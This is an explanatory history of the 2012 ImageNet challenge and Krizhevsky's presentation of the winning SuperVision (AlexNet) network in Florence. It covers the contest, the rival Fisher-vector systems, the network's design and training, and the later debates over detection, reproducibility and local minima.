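# The ImageNet 2012 workshop in Florence, where AlexNet was presented

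## The 2012 contest and the afternoon in Florence

On the afternoon of 12 October 2012, Alex Krizhevsky of the University of Toronto presented the neural network that had won that year's ImageNet challenge, a contest in naming the objects in photographs. He spoke at a workshop of the European Conference on Computer Vision (ECCV) in Florence. The network's error rate was 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the second-place team. Krizhevsky had entered the network with Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton under the team name SuperVision. Researchers later called it AlexNet, and many date the rise of deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, to its win.

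### ImageNet and the challenge

ImageNet is a database of labelled photographs that the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li began at Princeton in 2007 and released in 2009, the year she moved to Stanford. For its categories, Li used the nouns for visible things in WordNet, a database of English words grouped by meaning. Her group gathered candidate pictures from image search engines and had people check them. According to Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*, Li and her student Jia Deng calculated that the checking would take Princeton undergraduates more than 18 years. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, finished it in two years. *Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge 2012*, the organisers' slides for the Florence session (Deng, Berg and colleagues, 2012), lists 14,192,122 images in 21,841 categories for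 the database.

Few researchers noticed ImageNet at first, and Li turned part of it into a yearly contest, the ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge (ILSVRC). The organisers described the first round, which had 1,000 object categories, as a complement to PASCAL VOC, an older vision contest with 20 (ImageNet, 2010). By 2012 they were supplying 1,281,167 labelled photographs for training, between 732 and 1,300 per category, and another 50,000 for tuning. They scored the programs on 100,000 newly collected photographs whose labels they withheld.

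The 2012 contest had three tasks (ImageNet, 2012). In classification, a program listed up to five categories for each photograph. In localisation, it also drew a box around each object it named, and the area this box shared with the true box had to be more than half the area the two covered together. The third task, new that year, was to identify dog breeds. Given a photograph with a box around a dog, a program rated how likely the dog was to belong to each of 120 breeds. For each breed, the organisers scored how well the program ranked true members above other dogs, then averaged these scores over all the breeds to get the mean average precision (mAP).

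The best-known figures from the contest are for classification, and they are top-5 errors: the share of test photographs whose correct label is not among the program's five guesses. The organisers allowed five because each photograph had only one label, however many things it showed. Labelling every object in more than a million pictures would have cost too much, as Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014), in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, explain. They give the example of a photograph that shows a strawberry and an apple but has only the label "strawberry". Suppose a program answers apple, lemon, strawberry, fig, orange. One guess matches, so the program scores 0 on that photograph, meaning no error. If it answers apple, lemon, pomegranate, fig, orange, it scores 1, even though there really is an apple in the picture. The error over N photographs is the average:

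error = (1/N) Σᵢ minⱼ d(cᵢⱼ, Cᵢ)

Here Cᵢ is the label of photograph i, cᵢⱼ is the program's j-th guess for it, and d is 0 if the two agree and 1 if they do not.

The organisers had tried two other measures in the earlier rounds. One allowed a single guess, and the other penalised a near miss, such as the wrong breed of dog, less than a larger error, such as calling a dog a container ship. All three measures ranked the entries in the same order, so from 2012 the organisers kept only the simplest. Wrong labels are also a minor concern, because Russakovsky and her co-authors checked 1,500 of the test photographs by hand and found five mistakes.

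### How the rival systems worked

The other teams in the classification task all used hand-designed features, which are image measurements devised by researchers rather than learned by a program. *Image Classification with the Fisher Vector*, by Sánchez, Perronnin and colleagues, describes the standard method, which measures many small patches of the image, encodes the measurements, and pools them into one long signature for the whole picture. A classifier then labels the image from the signature alone.

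The University of Oxford's entry is a good example of a conventional approach, which is how the team itself described it. Simonyan, Aytar and colleagues (2012), in *OXFORD_VGG @ ILSVRC 2012*, start from a dense grid of patches at several sizes. For each patch they compute a SIFT descriptor, which summarises the directions in which brightness changes across the patch. They also compute some colour statistics and record the patch's position in the image.

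The next step is to compute the Fisher vector. The team has already fitted a statistical model of what patches generally look like, in this case a mixture of 1,024 bell-shaped clusters. The Fisher vector records, cluster by cluster, how a new image's patches differ from that model, which *Compressed Fisher Vectors for Large-Scale Image Classification* calls "universal". Oxford's version had about 135,000 numbers for SIFT and as many again for colour, so every image, whatever its size, became a list of about 270,000 numbers.

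The last stage is a set of support vector machines (SVMs), one per category. Each learns a boundary that separates its category from the other 999 with the widest possible margin, and the five categories with the highest scores become the five guesses. Training data shapes the clusters and the boundaries but doesn't change SIFT, which was designed by hand.

The University of Tokyo's team, ISI, used a variation of this method. *Scalable Multiclass Object Categorization with Fisher Based Features* (Gunji, Higuchi and colleagues, 2012) describes four kinds of measurement for the patches: SIFT, a colour version of SIFT, and two descriptors of texture and layout called LBP and GIST. Each kind has its own Fisher vector. The team kept 64 numbers per patch, recorded two kinds of deviation for each, used 256 clusters, and repeated the process for 8 regions of the image, so each vector has 64 × 2 ×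 256 × 8 = 262,144 numbers. Instead of using SVMs, ISI trained all the categories together with a method called Passive-Aggressive learning, because separately trained classifiers may score on different scales, which matters when choosing the best five of a thousand categories. Extracting the four sets of features took 800 processor-days, or about a week on the laboratory's 124 cores, and the full run took about two weeks.

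### Doubts about neural networks

SuperVision's entry was a convolutional neural network trained on raw pixel values, with no hand-designed features. Most vision researchers did not expect such a network to compete. Neural networks had done well on small problems. In the 1990s, for example, banks used Yann LeCun's networks to read cheques. But according to Understanding AI, attempts on larger and more complex images went badly, and by 2008 many researchers had moved on to SVMs and other methods with tidier mathematics. Li later compared the neural network of that time to "a dusty artifact encased in glass".

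Less than five years after the contest, Jitendra Malik, a computer vision researcher at Berkeley, explained in Communications of the ACM why he had been one of the doubters. He recalled an inside joke of the 1990s and 2000s that having the words "neural networks" in its title lowered a paper's chance of acceptance at NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The few who kept working on neural networks, including Hinton and LeCun, put much of their effort into learning from unlabelled data, which brought little success on the benchmarks the field cared about. Vision researchers regarded the small image collections MNIST and CIFAR as "toy datasets". Malik remembers telling Hinton that the vision community would need to see results on the real-world datasets it used. He likes to think the conversation helped inspire the ImageNet entry.

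That last part is Malik's own recollection, written after the advice had turned out well, and he puts it modestly. His account of the doubts is easier to check against the record, and the doubts look fairly reasonable. PASCAL VOC, the field's main benchmark, had 21,738 images in its 2012 edition, and Malik says it was too small to train a network with millions of parameters. A large network would therefore probably have done poorly on the data most vision researchers used, and a fair test needed something like ImageNet.

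### The official scores

ImageNet (2012) published results for seven teams, six of them in classification. The table gives each team's best score and includes both of SuperVision's entries.

| Entry | Classification, top-5 error | Localisation error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SuperVision, with extra training data | 15.315% | 33.5% |
| SuperVision, supplied data only | 16.422% | 34.2% |
| ISI (University of Tokyo) | 26.172% | 53.6% |
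| Oxford | 26.979% | 50.0% |
| XRCE/INRIA (Xerox's European laboratory and a French institute) | 27.058% | no entry |
| University of Amsterdam | 29.576% | no entry |
| LEAR-XRCE (also INRIA and Xerox) | 34.464% | no entry |

SuperVision's winning margin depends on which of its entries is counted. Its better entry, which was trained on additional photographs from ImageNet's autumn 2011 release, missed 15,315 of the 100,000 test photographs. Its entry that used only the supplied data missed 16,422, and ISI's system missed 26,172. SuperVision therefore beat ISI by 10.9 percentage points with the additional photographs and 9.8 without them, making 41% and 37% fewer errors respectively.

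The usual comparison of 15.3% with 26.2% is accurate, but 16.4% against 26.2% is a better comparison of methods, because ISI had no extra photographs. Russakovsky and colleagues use the 16.4% figure when they compare winners from different years. Chance in the choice of test photographs cannot explain either gap. They repeatedly resampled the test set to compute 99.9% confidence intervals, which run from 16.04% to 16.80% for SuperVision's supplied-data entry and from 25.71% to 26.65% for ISI's.

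The next three teams finished close together, with less than one point separating ISI from XRCE/INRIA. XRCE/INRIA's vectors had about a million numbers, nearly four times as many as Oxford's, which gave it an advantage of about a quarter of a point over Oxford's plain classification entry. Longer vectors had helped up to that point, and a version that XRCE/INRIA submitted with 64,000 numbers had an error of 33.4%. But further length now brought little improvement. One of the slides that Simonyan and colleagues from Oxford presented in Florence has the line "Saturation of FV-based approaches", where FV stands for Fisher vector.

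In 2010 a team led by NEC, the Japanese electronics company, won with an error rate of 28.2%, using SIFT and LBP features and an SVM classifier. Xerox's team won in 2011 with 25.8%, using compressed Fisher vectors. The best error rate fell by 2.4 points in 2011 and by 9.4 points in 2012, counting only entries that used just the data the contest supplied. Li wrote in her memoir that after the 2011 round it was time to start wondering whether she had lost her bet on ImageNet.

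The 2011 and 2012 results are not perfectly comparable, because for 2012 the organisers replaced 90 categories with dog breeds, which are hard to tell apart. This may be why ISI's second-place score in 2012 was slightly worse than the winning score of 2011. It may also be why the Xerox researchers' error rate rose from 25.8% to 27.1% even though, by their own validation tests, they had improved their training by about two points. If the 2012 photographs were harder to classify, the drop from 25.8% to 16.4% somewhat understates what SuperVision achieved.

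SuperVision's lead was even wider in localisation, with an error rate of 33.5% against Oxford's 50.0%, though only three teams entered. ISI won the dog task with an mAP of 0.323, ahead of XRCE/INRIA at 0.310 and the University of Jena at 0.246. The results list no SuperVision entry for the dog task, so SuperVision won both tasks it entered.

### Dates, place and programme

Entries were due on Sunday 30 September at 23:00 GMT, after an extension. On 8 October, the day the main conference opened in Florence, the organisers sent preliminary results to the participants. The workshop session followed on Friday 12 October, and ImageNet published the full results the next day.

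The competing teams therefore knew who had won four days before Krizhevsky spoke, and their slides support this. ISI's presentation has a table listing SuperVision at 0.153 and ISI at 0.262. Oxford's lists SuperVision at 0.16422 and marks the gap as 9.8 points, so both versions of the margin were already in use. The organisers began posting the slides on 21 October, so late edits are possible, but the preliminary results came out early enough to explain the figures without them. Oxford's table gives SuperVision's method as "DBN", presumably "deep belief network", an older design associated with Hinton. The team evidently knew the score but perhaps had only a rough idea of the method. Li also knew the result. She had a baby at home in California and had planned to skip the trip, but the result changed her mind. It may well have been news to audience members who had not taken part in the contest.

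The ImageNet session was part of the PASCAL VOC workshop, as the sessions of 2010 and 2011 had been. The programme of ECCV (2012) lists nine workshops for the day, with this one in Room A on the first floor of the Palazzo degli Affari. Its six organisers included Li and Alexander Berg, who both helped organise the ImageNet challenge, and Andrew Zisserman, a member of the Oxford team.

Li was scheduled to open at 15:30 with half an hour on the contest and its results. Oxford was to follow from 16:00 to 16:25 and, after a break, ISI from 16:40 to 17:05. The winners were last, from 17:05 to 17:30, with discussion afterward until 18:00.

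## What Krizhevsky's talk said

Krizhevsky had 25 minutes. His 27 slides survive as *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* by Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012). The paper the team published at NIPS that December has the same title and gives many details that the slides lack.

### Neurons, filters and pooling

After the title and an outline, Krizhevsky explained what an artificial neuron computes. He evidently expected an audience of vision researchers who knew little about neural networks.

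A neuron takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, and adds up the results. It then applies a fixed function to the total, x. In SuperVision's network the function was max(0, x), so a neuron outputs its total if that is positive and 0 otherwise. Suppose the inputs are 2, 1 and 3 and the weights are 0.5, −1 and 0.2. The total is 1 − 1 + 0.6 = 0.6, and the neuron outputs 0.6. If the last weight were −0.2, the total would be −0.6 and the output 0. Neurons in the next layer take these outputs as inputs. The last layer gives a probability for each of the 1,000 categories.

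The next slides covered convolution. In an ordinary network, every neuron has its own weights for everything in the layer below. In a convolutional network, each neuron takes input from one small area of the image, and neurons all over the image share a single set of weights, called a filter. *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors* (Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues, July 2012), whose authors include all three members of SuperVision, explains the reasoning. Small areas of an image hold useful clues about the object in it, and the same kinds of structure can appear anywhere. A filter that responds to a vertical edge in one corner should therefore be useful in the others.

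Sharing weights greatly reduces the number a network needs. The network's first layer had 96 filters, each covering 11 × 11 pixels in three colours, so its more than 250,000 neurons shared 96 × 363 = 34,848 weights. The slides list 253,440 neurons in this layer, while the 2017 reprint of the paper lists 290,400. The reprint is probably right, because 290,400 neurons make 96 grids of 55 × 55, while 253,440 can't be divided into 96 equal square grids.

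Max-pooling came next. The network's pooling layers slide a 3 × 3 window across each filter's outputs, two positions at a time, and keep only the largest value in each window. This shrinks the grid and makes the network less sensitive to exact position, because the largest value in a window often stays the same when an edge shifts slightly.

### The whole network

SuperVision's network had five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones, in which every neuron takes input from every neuron in the layer below. Max-pooling followed the first, second and fifth layers. The first two fully connected layers had 4,096 neurons each. The last had 1,000, one per category, and a function called softmax turned their outputs into probabilities that add up to 1. According to the slides, the network had 650,000 neurons, 630 million connections and 60 million parameters, the numbers that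 training adjusts.

Most of the parameters were in the first fully connected layer. The last pooling step left 256 grids of 6 × 6, or 9,216 numbers, and connecting these to 4,096 neurons took about 37.7 million weights. The convolutional layers had far fewer, but when the team removed any of the middle layers, the error rate for a single guess rose by about two percentage points.

Krizhevsky's overview slide notes that all the feature extractors start as random noise and learn from the data, and it includes the line "More data = good". The next slide shows the 96 filters of the first layer after training. Many respond to edges or stripes at a particular angle, and others to blobs of colour. So the network had learned from the photographs something close to the brightness measurements that researchers had designed by hand for SIFT.

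The same overview slide describes the training as "Entirely supervised", meaning the network learned only from labelled photographs. The "DBN" in Oxford's slides, shown about an hour earlier, was therefore wrong if it meant a deep belief network, which first learns without labels. In the NIPS paper, SuperVision explains that it left out this kind of preliminary training to keep the experiments simple, although it expected such training to help.

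### Training

To train the network, the program runs photographs through it and compares the output probabilities with the correct labels. It then works from the last layer back to the first, calculating how much the error would change if each weight changed slightly. This is backpropagation, which Krizhevsky and colleagues call "just repeated application of the chain rule", the calculus rule for functions inside other functions. Finally, the program moves every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error.

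Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) makes these corrections after every few examples instead of after the whole collection. SuperVision used batches of 128 photographs and went through the training set about 90 times, making about 900,000 corrections. The team began with fairly large steps and divided their size by ten whenever the error stopped falling on the validation photographs, which were not used in training.

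Using max(0, x) sped up training considerably. The usual function at the time was tanh, an S-shaped curve that levels off at −1 and 1. On his slide, Krizhevsky labeled tanh "Very bad (slow to train)" and max(0, x) "Very good (quick to train)". When a neuron's total input is far from zero, tanh is almost flat, so changing the weights hardly affects the output and training corrects them only slightly. In contrast, max(0, x) keeps rising however large its input gets.

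The team tested the difference on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. A four-layer network with max(0, x) reached a training error of 25% six times faster than the same network with tanh. Hinton and his co-authors mention a drawback of max(0, x) in their July paper. If a neuron's total is negative for every photograph, it always outputs 0 and never learns. SuperVision reduced this risk by adding 1 to the totals in most layers at the start of training.

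Krizhevsky said training took about a week on two NVIDIA GPUs, graphics processors that can do many multiplications at once. The paper gives the time as five to six days and identifies the GPUs as GTX 580s with 3 GB of memory each. The network was too big for one GPU, so the team put half of the neurons on each and let the two exchange data only at certain layers. This lowered the top-5 error by 1.2 percentage points compared with a network that had half as many filters and ran on one GPU.

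One training run took a week. Krizhevsky kept adjusting and retraining the network for a year, according to *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code* (Hsu, 2025), an article for the Computer History Museum. He used a computer in his bedroom at his parents' house.

### Overfitting and averaging

A network with this many parameters can fit its training photographs very closely and still do badly on new ones, which is called overfitting. Each photograph's label is one of 1,000 categories, so it carries about 10 bits of information. The 1.28 million training labels therefore provide about 13 million bits, far too few to determine 60 million parameters. Krizhevsky wrote on his slide about overfitting that the network "overfits a lot".

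His first remedy was to vary the photographs. The team had reduced each one to 256 × 256 pixels and trained the network on randomly placed 224 × 224 patches and their mirror images. The labels remained correct because a slight shift or a mirror flip doesn't change what kind of object a photograph shows. By the team's count, this made the training set 2,048 times larger (32 × 32 positions, each in two orientations), although patches from the same photograph are very similar. Without this variation, the team would have had to use a much smaller network.

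The network also used patches when it classified a new photograph. It processed ten of them, namely the four corners, the centre and the mirror images of these five, and averaged the probabilities. Here is an invented example with two patches and three categories:

| | Cat | Dog | Fox |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Patch 1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Patch 2 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

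The network gives cat the higher probability on the first patch and dog the higher probability on the second. Dog has the higher average because its probability on the second patch is higher than cat's on the first. The averages add up to 1, so they are also probabilities. On the 2010 test photographs, averaging over ten patches reduced the network's top-5 error from 18.3% to 17.0%.

Krizhevsky pointed out on the same slide that predictions from an SVM would need "score normalization or calibration" before anyone could combine them this way. Separately trained classifiers may score on different scales, which is also the reason ISI gave for avoiding SVMs. Suppose one set of SVMs scores a photograph 0.9 for cat and 0.1 for dog, putting cat clearly ahead. A second set, whose scores run ten times larger, gives 2 for cat and 3 for dog, putting dog slightly ahead. The plain averages are 1.45 for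 cat and 1.55 for dog, so dog wins. If the second set's scores are first divided by ten, the averages are 0.55 and 0.2, and cat wins. The network's outputs don't have this problem because they are probabilities, which always run from 0 to 1.

The rival teams did have to calibrate their scores. The University of Amsterdam fitted a statistical curve to its SVM scores to put them on a common scale, and Simonyan and colleagues ranked Oxford's categories by calibrated scores. But this could take little work. Gunji and colleagues at ISI took three minutes to learn how much weight to give each of their classifiers, which cut their error from 27.0% to 26.2% in ImageNet's results. Not needing calibration was convenient for SuperVision, but can explain very little of its ten-point lead.

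The second remedy for overfitting was dropout, which the July paper had introduced. Each time a photograph goes through the network during training, every neuron in the two 4,096-neuron layers has a 0.5 probability of having its output set to zero. Hinton and colleagues argue that neurons otherwise come to depend on one another, so that each is useful only when several particular others correct its mistakes. Such combinations can suit the training photographs perfectly and fail on new ones. With dropout, each neuron has to learn something useful in many different combinations, because any of the others may be missing.

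Dropout is also a way to average many networks with little computation. Each random selection of neurons amounts to a different network, though all of them share the same weights. For new photographs, the program uses every neuron and halves their outputs, because twice as many are active as in training. The result is close to an average over all the possible networks.

In the July paper, dropout cut the single-guess error of an earlier ImageNet network from 48.6% to 42.4% on the 2010 data. This 6.2-point drop probably overstates the effect of dropout alone. According to the paper's appendix, the network without dropout also lacked the two large fully connected layers, because they overfitted badly without it. Training took about four days with dropout and two days without.

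Dropout became standard practice, but developers of large language models have recently been leaving it out. *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining* (2025) found that models that went through their training text only once did better without dropout. SuperVision's network went through the same photographs about 90 times, which gave it much more opportunity to overfit.

### Storage

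Krizhevsky then said that the system needed to keep only the photographs on disk, as 27 GB of JPEG files. While the GPUs trained on one batch, the computer copied the next to their memory, cut patches from a third and loaded a fourth from disk. Preparing the patches therefore added almost nothing to the training time.

The rival systems had to store a description of every photograph. Each description took 64,000 numbers for LEAR-XRCE, for example, and about a million for XRCE/INRIA's better entry. Sánchez and Perronnin calculate in *High-Dimensional Signature Compression for Large-Scale Image Classification* that a description with 524,000 numbers takes 2 MB, or about 2.8 TB for all the photographs in the 2010 contest. That is roughly a hundred times SuperVision's 27 GB. They warn that with so much data a computer can spend more time reading and writing than calculating.

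Oxford, ISI and XRCE/INRIA all compressed their vectors with product quantisation. ISI's version cut each vector into pieces of eight numbers and replaced each piece with the nearest of 256 standard pieces. Recording which standard piece was used takes 8 bits, or one bit per number instead of the usual 32. Even with this compression, ISI's four Fisher vectors for the training photographs would have come to about 170 GB.

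Storage may not have held the rivals back, though. Sánchez and Perronnin could compress their descriptions by a factor of 64 to 128 with little loss of accuracy, which would reduce 2.8 TB to between 22 and 44 GB, about the size of SuperVision's JPEGs. The network's real advantage here was simplicity, but it required more computation because it processed every photograph afresh on each of its 90 passes.

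### What the slides leave out

The last slides show example photographs, some with the categories the network predicted and others with boxes around the objects. Neither the slides nor the paper explains how the system produced the boxes, although it won the localisation task by more than 16 points.

The final two slides show retrieval experiments. The team took a photograph from the 2010 test set and searched for the training photographs whose 4,096 values in the last hidden layer were most similar to its own. In the paper's examples, the search finds photographs of dogs and elephants in various poses, and most of these photographs have little in common with the original pixel by pixel. This is some evidence that the network responded to the kind of object in a picture as well as to its colours and outlines, but the examples were selected and the slides give no score for the task.

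Krizhevsky's slides don't compare SuperVision with the other teams or give its error rate. The audience could get both from the Oxford and ISI talks, and from the slides that Deng and colleagues prepared for Li's opening.

A more important omission is that the winning entry combined several networks. The slides mention combining "the predictions of different models" only in passing, but the paper gives the details. One network of the kind Krizhevsky described had a top-5 error of 18.2%. Averaging the predictions of five similar networks reduced this to 16.4%, the score of SuperVision's entry that used only the supplied data. The winning 15.3% came from seven networks. The team had first trained two of them on the whole autumn 2011 release of ImageNet, which had 15 million photographs in 22,000 categories, and then retrained them on the contest's data. The names of the files that SuperVision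 submitted fit this account, since one joins seven labels and the other joins five.

If AlexNet means the single network in the slides, its error rate is 18.2%, not the often-quoted 15.3%. That network beat ISI's 26.2% by 8 points, nearly three quarters of the winning margin of 10.9 points. Averaging five networks cut the error by another 1.8 points, and adding two networks with extra training data cut it by 1.1 more. ISI's score also came from a combination of classifiers, so comparing it with a single network is, if anything, unfair to SuperVision.

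## The objections and what became of them

The programme left half an hour for discussion after Krizhevsky's talk. Malik, the Berkeley researcher who had been one of the doubters, attended the workshop. In 2017 he wrote in Communications of the ACM that the results had impressed everyone but that people disagreed about how general they were. Some doubted that success at labelling whole photographs would extend to tasks such as object detection. Some wondered whether the result was too fragile for other groups to repeat. People also worried about stochastic gradient descent, which can get stuck in local minima, settings of the weights that no small change improves but that may be far from the best.

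Girshick, Donahue and colleagues gave an earlier account in *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation* (2013), writing that people at the workshop "vigorously debated" what the result meant. They reduce the debate to the question about detection. Malik co-wrote the paper, so the two accounts are not independent, and neither names who raised the doubts.

Neither account mentions the further objection that ImageNet was a poor test of vision. But researchers had worried about standard datasets before 2012, and many have examined ImageNet since.

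### Object detection

A detection program has to find every object of certain kinds in a photograph and draw a box around each. SuperVision won an easier task, localisation, in which a program had five attempts and needed to box only one example of the labelled object. According to Russakovsky and colleagues, SuperVision used a regression model to calculate the box's coordinates from the image. They consider this weaker than the deformable part model, which Oxford and ISI used. That model, a standard detection method of the time, searches the image with a template for the whole object and smaller templates for parts that can shift a little.

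The organisers' analysis of the 2012 results, on the ImageNet website, gives the doubters some support. It ranks the categories by how often a box copied from one photograph would fit the object in another, which for basketballs is about once in 1,200 tries. SuperVision localised objects more accurately than Oxford in 825 of the 1,000 categories, but Oxford did better on the 239 hardest by this measure, taken together. Oxford led by 69 percentage points on bearskins and similar military hats, which fill about 3% of the picture on average, and by 65 points on volleyballs. A network can name the object in a photograph without locating it precisely, and max-pooling discards some of the information about its position.

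Girshick and his colleagues at Berkeley built a system called R-CNN, short for "regions with CNN features", to answer the question. They trained a copy of SuperVision's network on the 2012 contest's photographs and used it to find objects as follows:

1. A program called selective search picks out about 2,000 regions of the photograph that might contain an object of any kind.
2. The system stretches or squashes each region, along with a thin border around it, to 227 × 227 pixels, because the network accepts only one size.
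3. The network turns each region into 4,096 numbers, the outputs of its last hidden layer.
4. For each kind of object, an SVM scores the region from these numbers.
5. If two regions overlap heavily, the system drops the one with the lower score for that kind of object.

R-CNN therefore kept the rival teams' type of classifier and replaced their hand-designed features with learned ones.

PASCAL VOC had too few photographs to train such a network from scratch, so the Berkeley team trained it on ImageNet first. They then replaced its 1,000 outputs with 21, one for each PASCAL class and one for background. In the second stage, called fine-tuning, they continued training on regions from PASCAL photographs, with steps a tenth as large as before, so that the network could adapt without losing what it had learned.

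Girshick and colleagues report these scores on the 2010 edition of PASCAL VOC:

| System | mAP |
| --- | --- |
| Deformable part models | 33.4% |
| University of Amsterdam, same regions with older features | 35.1% |
| SegDPM, the leader on PASCAL's scoreboard at the time | 40.4% |
| R-CNN | 50.2% |
| R-CNN with a final correction to the boxes | 53.7% |

The closest comparison is with Amsterdam's system, which also used selective search, so better candidate regions cannot explain R-CNN's lead of 18.6 points. The Berkeley team also avoided tuning R-CNN to the test photographs by making their design choices on the 2007 edition and submitting each of the two versions for scoring only once.

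The 2007 tests also show how much the network had learned from ImageNet alone. Before fine-tuning, when only its SVMs had been trained on PASCAL, R-CNN scored 46.2% mAP, 12.5 points more than the deformable part model's 33.7%. Even with only the convolutional layers, which hold about 6% of the parameters, R-CNN scored 44.2%. Fine-tuning the full network raised its score by 8 points to 54.2%.

R-CNN was trained on more than a million extra labelled photographs, so the comparison is not purely one of methods. This matters less here, because the doubters were asking whether learning from ImageNet would be useful elsewhere. The gain varied widely between classes. R-CNN scored 70.0% on dogs, against 17.8% for deformable part models, but 35.9% on bottles, against 35.5%. Dogs gained the most, possibly in part because ImageNet includes 120 dog breeds. Bottles are the smallest objects in PASCAL, filling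 7% of the picture on average, so the weakness with small objects remained.

Using a convolutional network also did not guarantee success. ILSVRC added a detection task in 2013, and the five entries that Girshick and his co-authors name as using such networks scored between 1.0% and 22.6%. The winner, from Amsterdam, still relied on hand-designed colour measurements and used a network to adjust its scores. R-CNN later reached 31.4% on the same test. The doubters seem to have been right that detection needed new ideas, but wrong if they expected the network to contribute little.

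### Reproducing the result

In October 2012 one team had won one contest, with a network that Krizhevsky had spent a year adjusting, so it was reasonable to wonder how much of the result depended on his skill.

The Berkeley team's copy of SuperVision's network, made for R-CNN, is a direct test of whether the result depended on getting every detail right. The team trained the copy with Caffe, an open-source program for neural networks, and simplified the training. With a single guess per photograph, the copy's error on the 2012 validation photographs was 2.2 percentage points higher than SuperVision's. The team attributes the difference to its simplifications. The difference would have been much larger if every detail had been essential.

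The 2013 contest was a broader test. It used the same photographs and categories as in 2012 and attracted 24 teams, more than the previous three years combined. Russakovsky and colleagues write that the "vast majority" of entries used deep convolutional networks, but give no exact count. Nine of the 18 teams with a classification score beat SuperVision's 2012 error rate of 16.4%. Clarifai, Matthew Zeiler's entry, averaged several large networks trained with dropout and won with an error rate of 11.7%.

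Two of the teams that SuperVision had beaten in 2012 were among the nine. Oxford's error rate fell from 27.0% to 15.2%, and Amsterdam's from 29.6% to 14.3%. The University of Tokyo improved much less, from 26.2% to 24.4%.

Reproducing the result still took skill. Among teams that list SuperVision's paper as a main reference for their method, error rates ranged from 13.0% for the National University of Singapore to 20.9% for a team from Saint Petersburg. The Saint Petersburg result was worse than SuperVision's 16.4% but more than five points better than any of SuperVision's rivals had managed a year earlier, so even an imperfect copy apparently kept much of the advantage.

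By 2014 it would have been hard to maintain that the 2012 result was a fluke. Almost all of that year's 36 teams used convolutional networks, and a Google team won with GoogLeNet, which had an error rate of 6.7%. The entries were not all independent reconstructions, because several cite Caffe, and teams using it did not have to write their own GPU code. But that also meant people without Krizhevsky's programming ability could now train such networks.

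### Local minima

Here is an invented example of a local minimum, for a network with a single weight:

| Weight | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Error | 9 | 5 | 7 | 4 | 2 | 6 |

If training starts at 0 and moves one place at a time, it stops at 1, because the error is higher on both sides, and never reaches 4, where the error is lowest. If it starts at 3, it reaches 4. The random differences between batches can sometimes carry SGD out of a shallow dip. SuperVision's network had 60 million weights, and nobody could check whether a much better setting existed.

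Training an SVM minimizes a convex, or bowl-shaped, measure of error, so any minimum is the best possible one and the starting point doesn't matter. Researchers used to that guarantee had good reason to be uneasy about neural networks, whose training began with random numbers and might end somewhere different each time.

But a network doesn't need the best setting of its weights to be useful, only a good one that training reaches reliably. The reproductions are evidence that it does. The Berkeley team's network started from its own random weights and was trained with a simpler procedure, yet it performed only slightly worse than SuperVision's. If good settings were rare, most of the teams that tried the method in 2013 should have ended up with bad ones.

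Krizhevsky's own slides gave another reason not to worry too much that SGD might miss a lower minimum. If the network "overfits a lot", as he put it, its main problem was its performance on new photographs, not a failure of SGD to reduce the training error. A lower minimum on the training photographs might not have helped with new ones, and might even have made the overfitting worse.

Results kept improving as researchers added layers, even though larger networks could have been harder to train. When Girshick and his colleagues replaced SuperVision's design in R-CNN with a 16-layer network from Oxford, the mAP on the 2007 PASCAL photographs rose from 58.5% to 66.0%. This suggests that local minima were not what limited the networks, though it doesn't prove that SGD had found the best weights for either one.

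Malik, a former sceptic, wrote in Communications of the ACM in 2017 that getting SGD to work well was "an art", but one that students, researchers and company employees could master, with reproducible results in many settings. Those results satisfied him, though he acknowledged that there was still no convincing theoretical proof of SGD's robustness, the guarantee that people had asked for in Florence. He was content to leave the explanation to theorists while experimenters carried on.

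### ImageNet as a test of vision

A year before the Florence workshop, Antonio Torralba and Alexei Efros published a study of bias in image datasets. Russakovsky and colleagues cite it on the importance of examining the bias in any standard dataset. ImageNet was open to this kind of criticism because each photograph had only one label, and the labelled object was often large and easy to find.

In the analysis on the ImageNet website, the organisers compared their contest's photographs with PASCAL's and looked separately at the 562 categories whose objects were hardest to localise.

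| Average per category | PASCAL VOC | ILSVRC, all 1,000 | ILSVRC, hardest 562 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chance that a copied box fits | 8.8% | 20.8% | 8.8% |
| Share of the picture an object fills | 24.1% | 35.8% | 25.1% |
| Labelled objects per picture | 1.69 | 1.59 | 1.91 |
| Distracting regions per picture | 130 | 107 | 125 |

On average, ILSVRC's photographs were easier than PASCAL's by all four measures. The organisers chose the hardest 562 categories so that the first measure would match PASCAL's, but the other three also came out close, so more than half the contest's categories were about as difficult as the older benchmark. The organisers had an interest in defending their dataset, and an error in an earlier version of the analysis had favoured it. That version listed only 75 distracting regions per picture for PASCAL and 107 for the hardest 562 categories, which made ImageNet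 look more cluttered.

SuperVision was more accurate than ISI across the whole range of difficulty and in nearly every category, so easy photographs do not explain its win in classification. Its biggest lead was 52 percentage points, for weasels, while ISI's biggest was 6, for categories such as fountains. Both teams also had the same labels, so labelling errors would have to favour SuperVision heavily to produce its ten-point lead.

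The labels did become a problem as error rates fell. Russakovsky and colleagues examined about 100 of GoogLeNet's mistakes from 2014 and attributed 24% of them to photographs that contained several of the contest's objects, with little sign of which one had been labelled. Ambiguous labels make up a large part of the remaining errors at an error rate of 6%, whereas a system at 26% still has plenty of real mistakes to correct. *Are we done with ImageNet?* describes a more careful relabelling of the validation photographs. The gains of then-recent classifiers were substantially smaller on the new labels than on the original ones, which suggests that some of the apparent progress came from learning the quirks of ImageNet's labelling.

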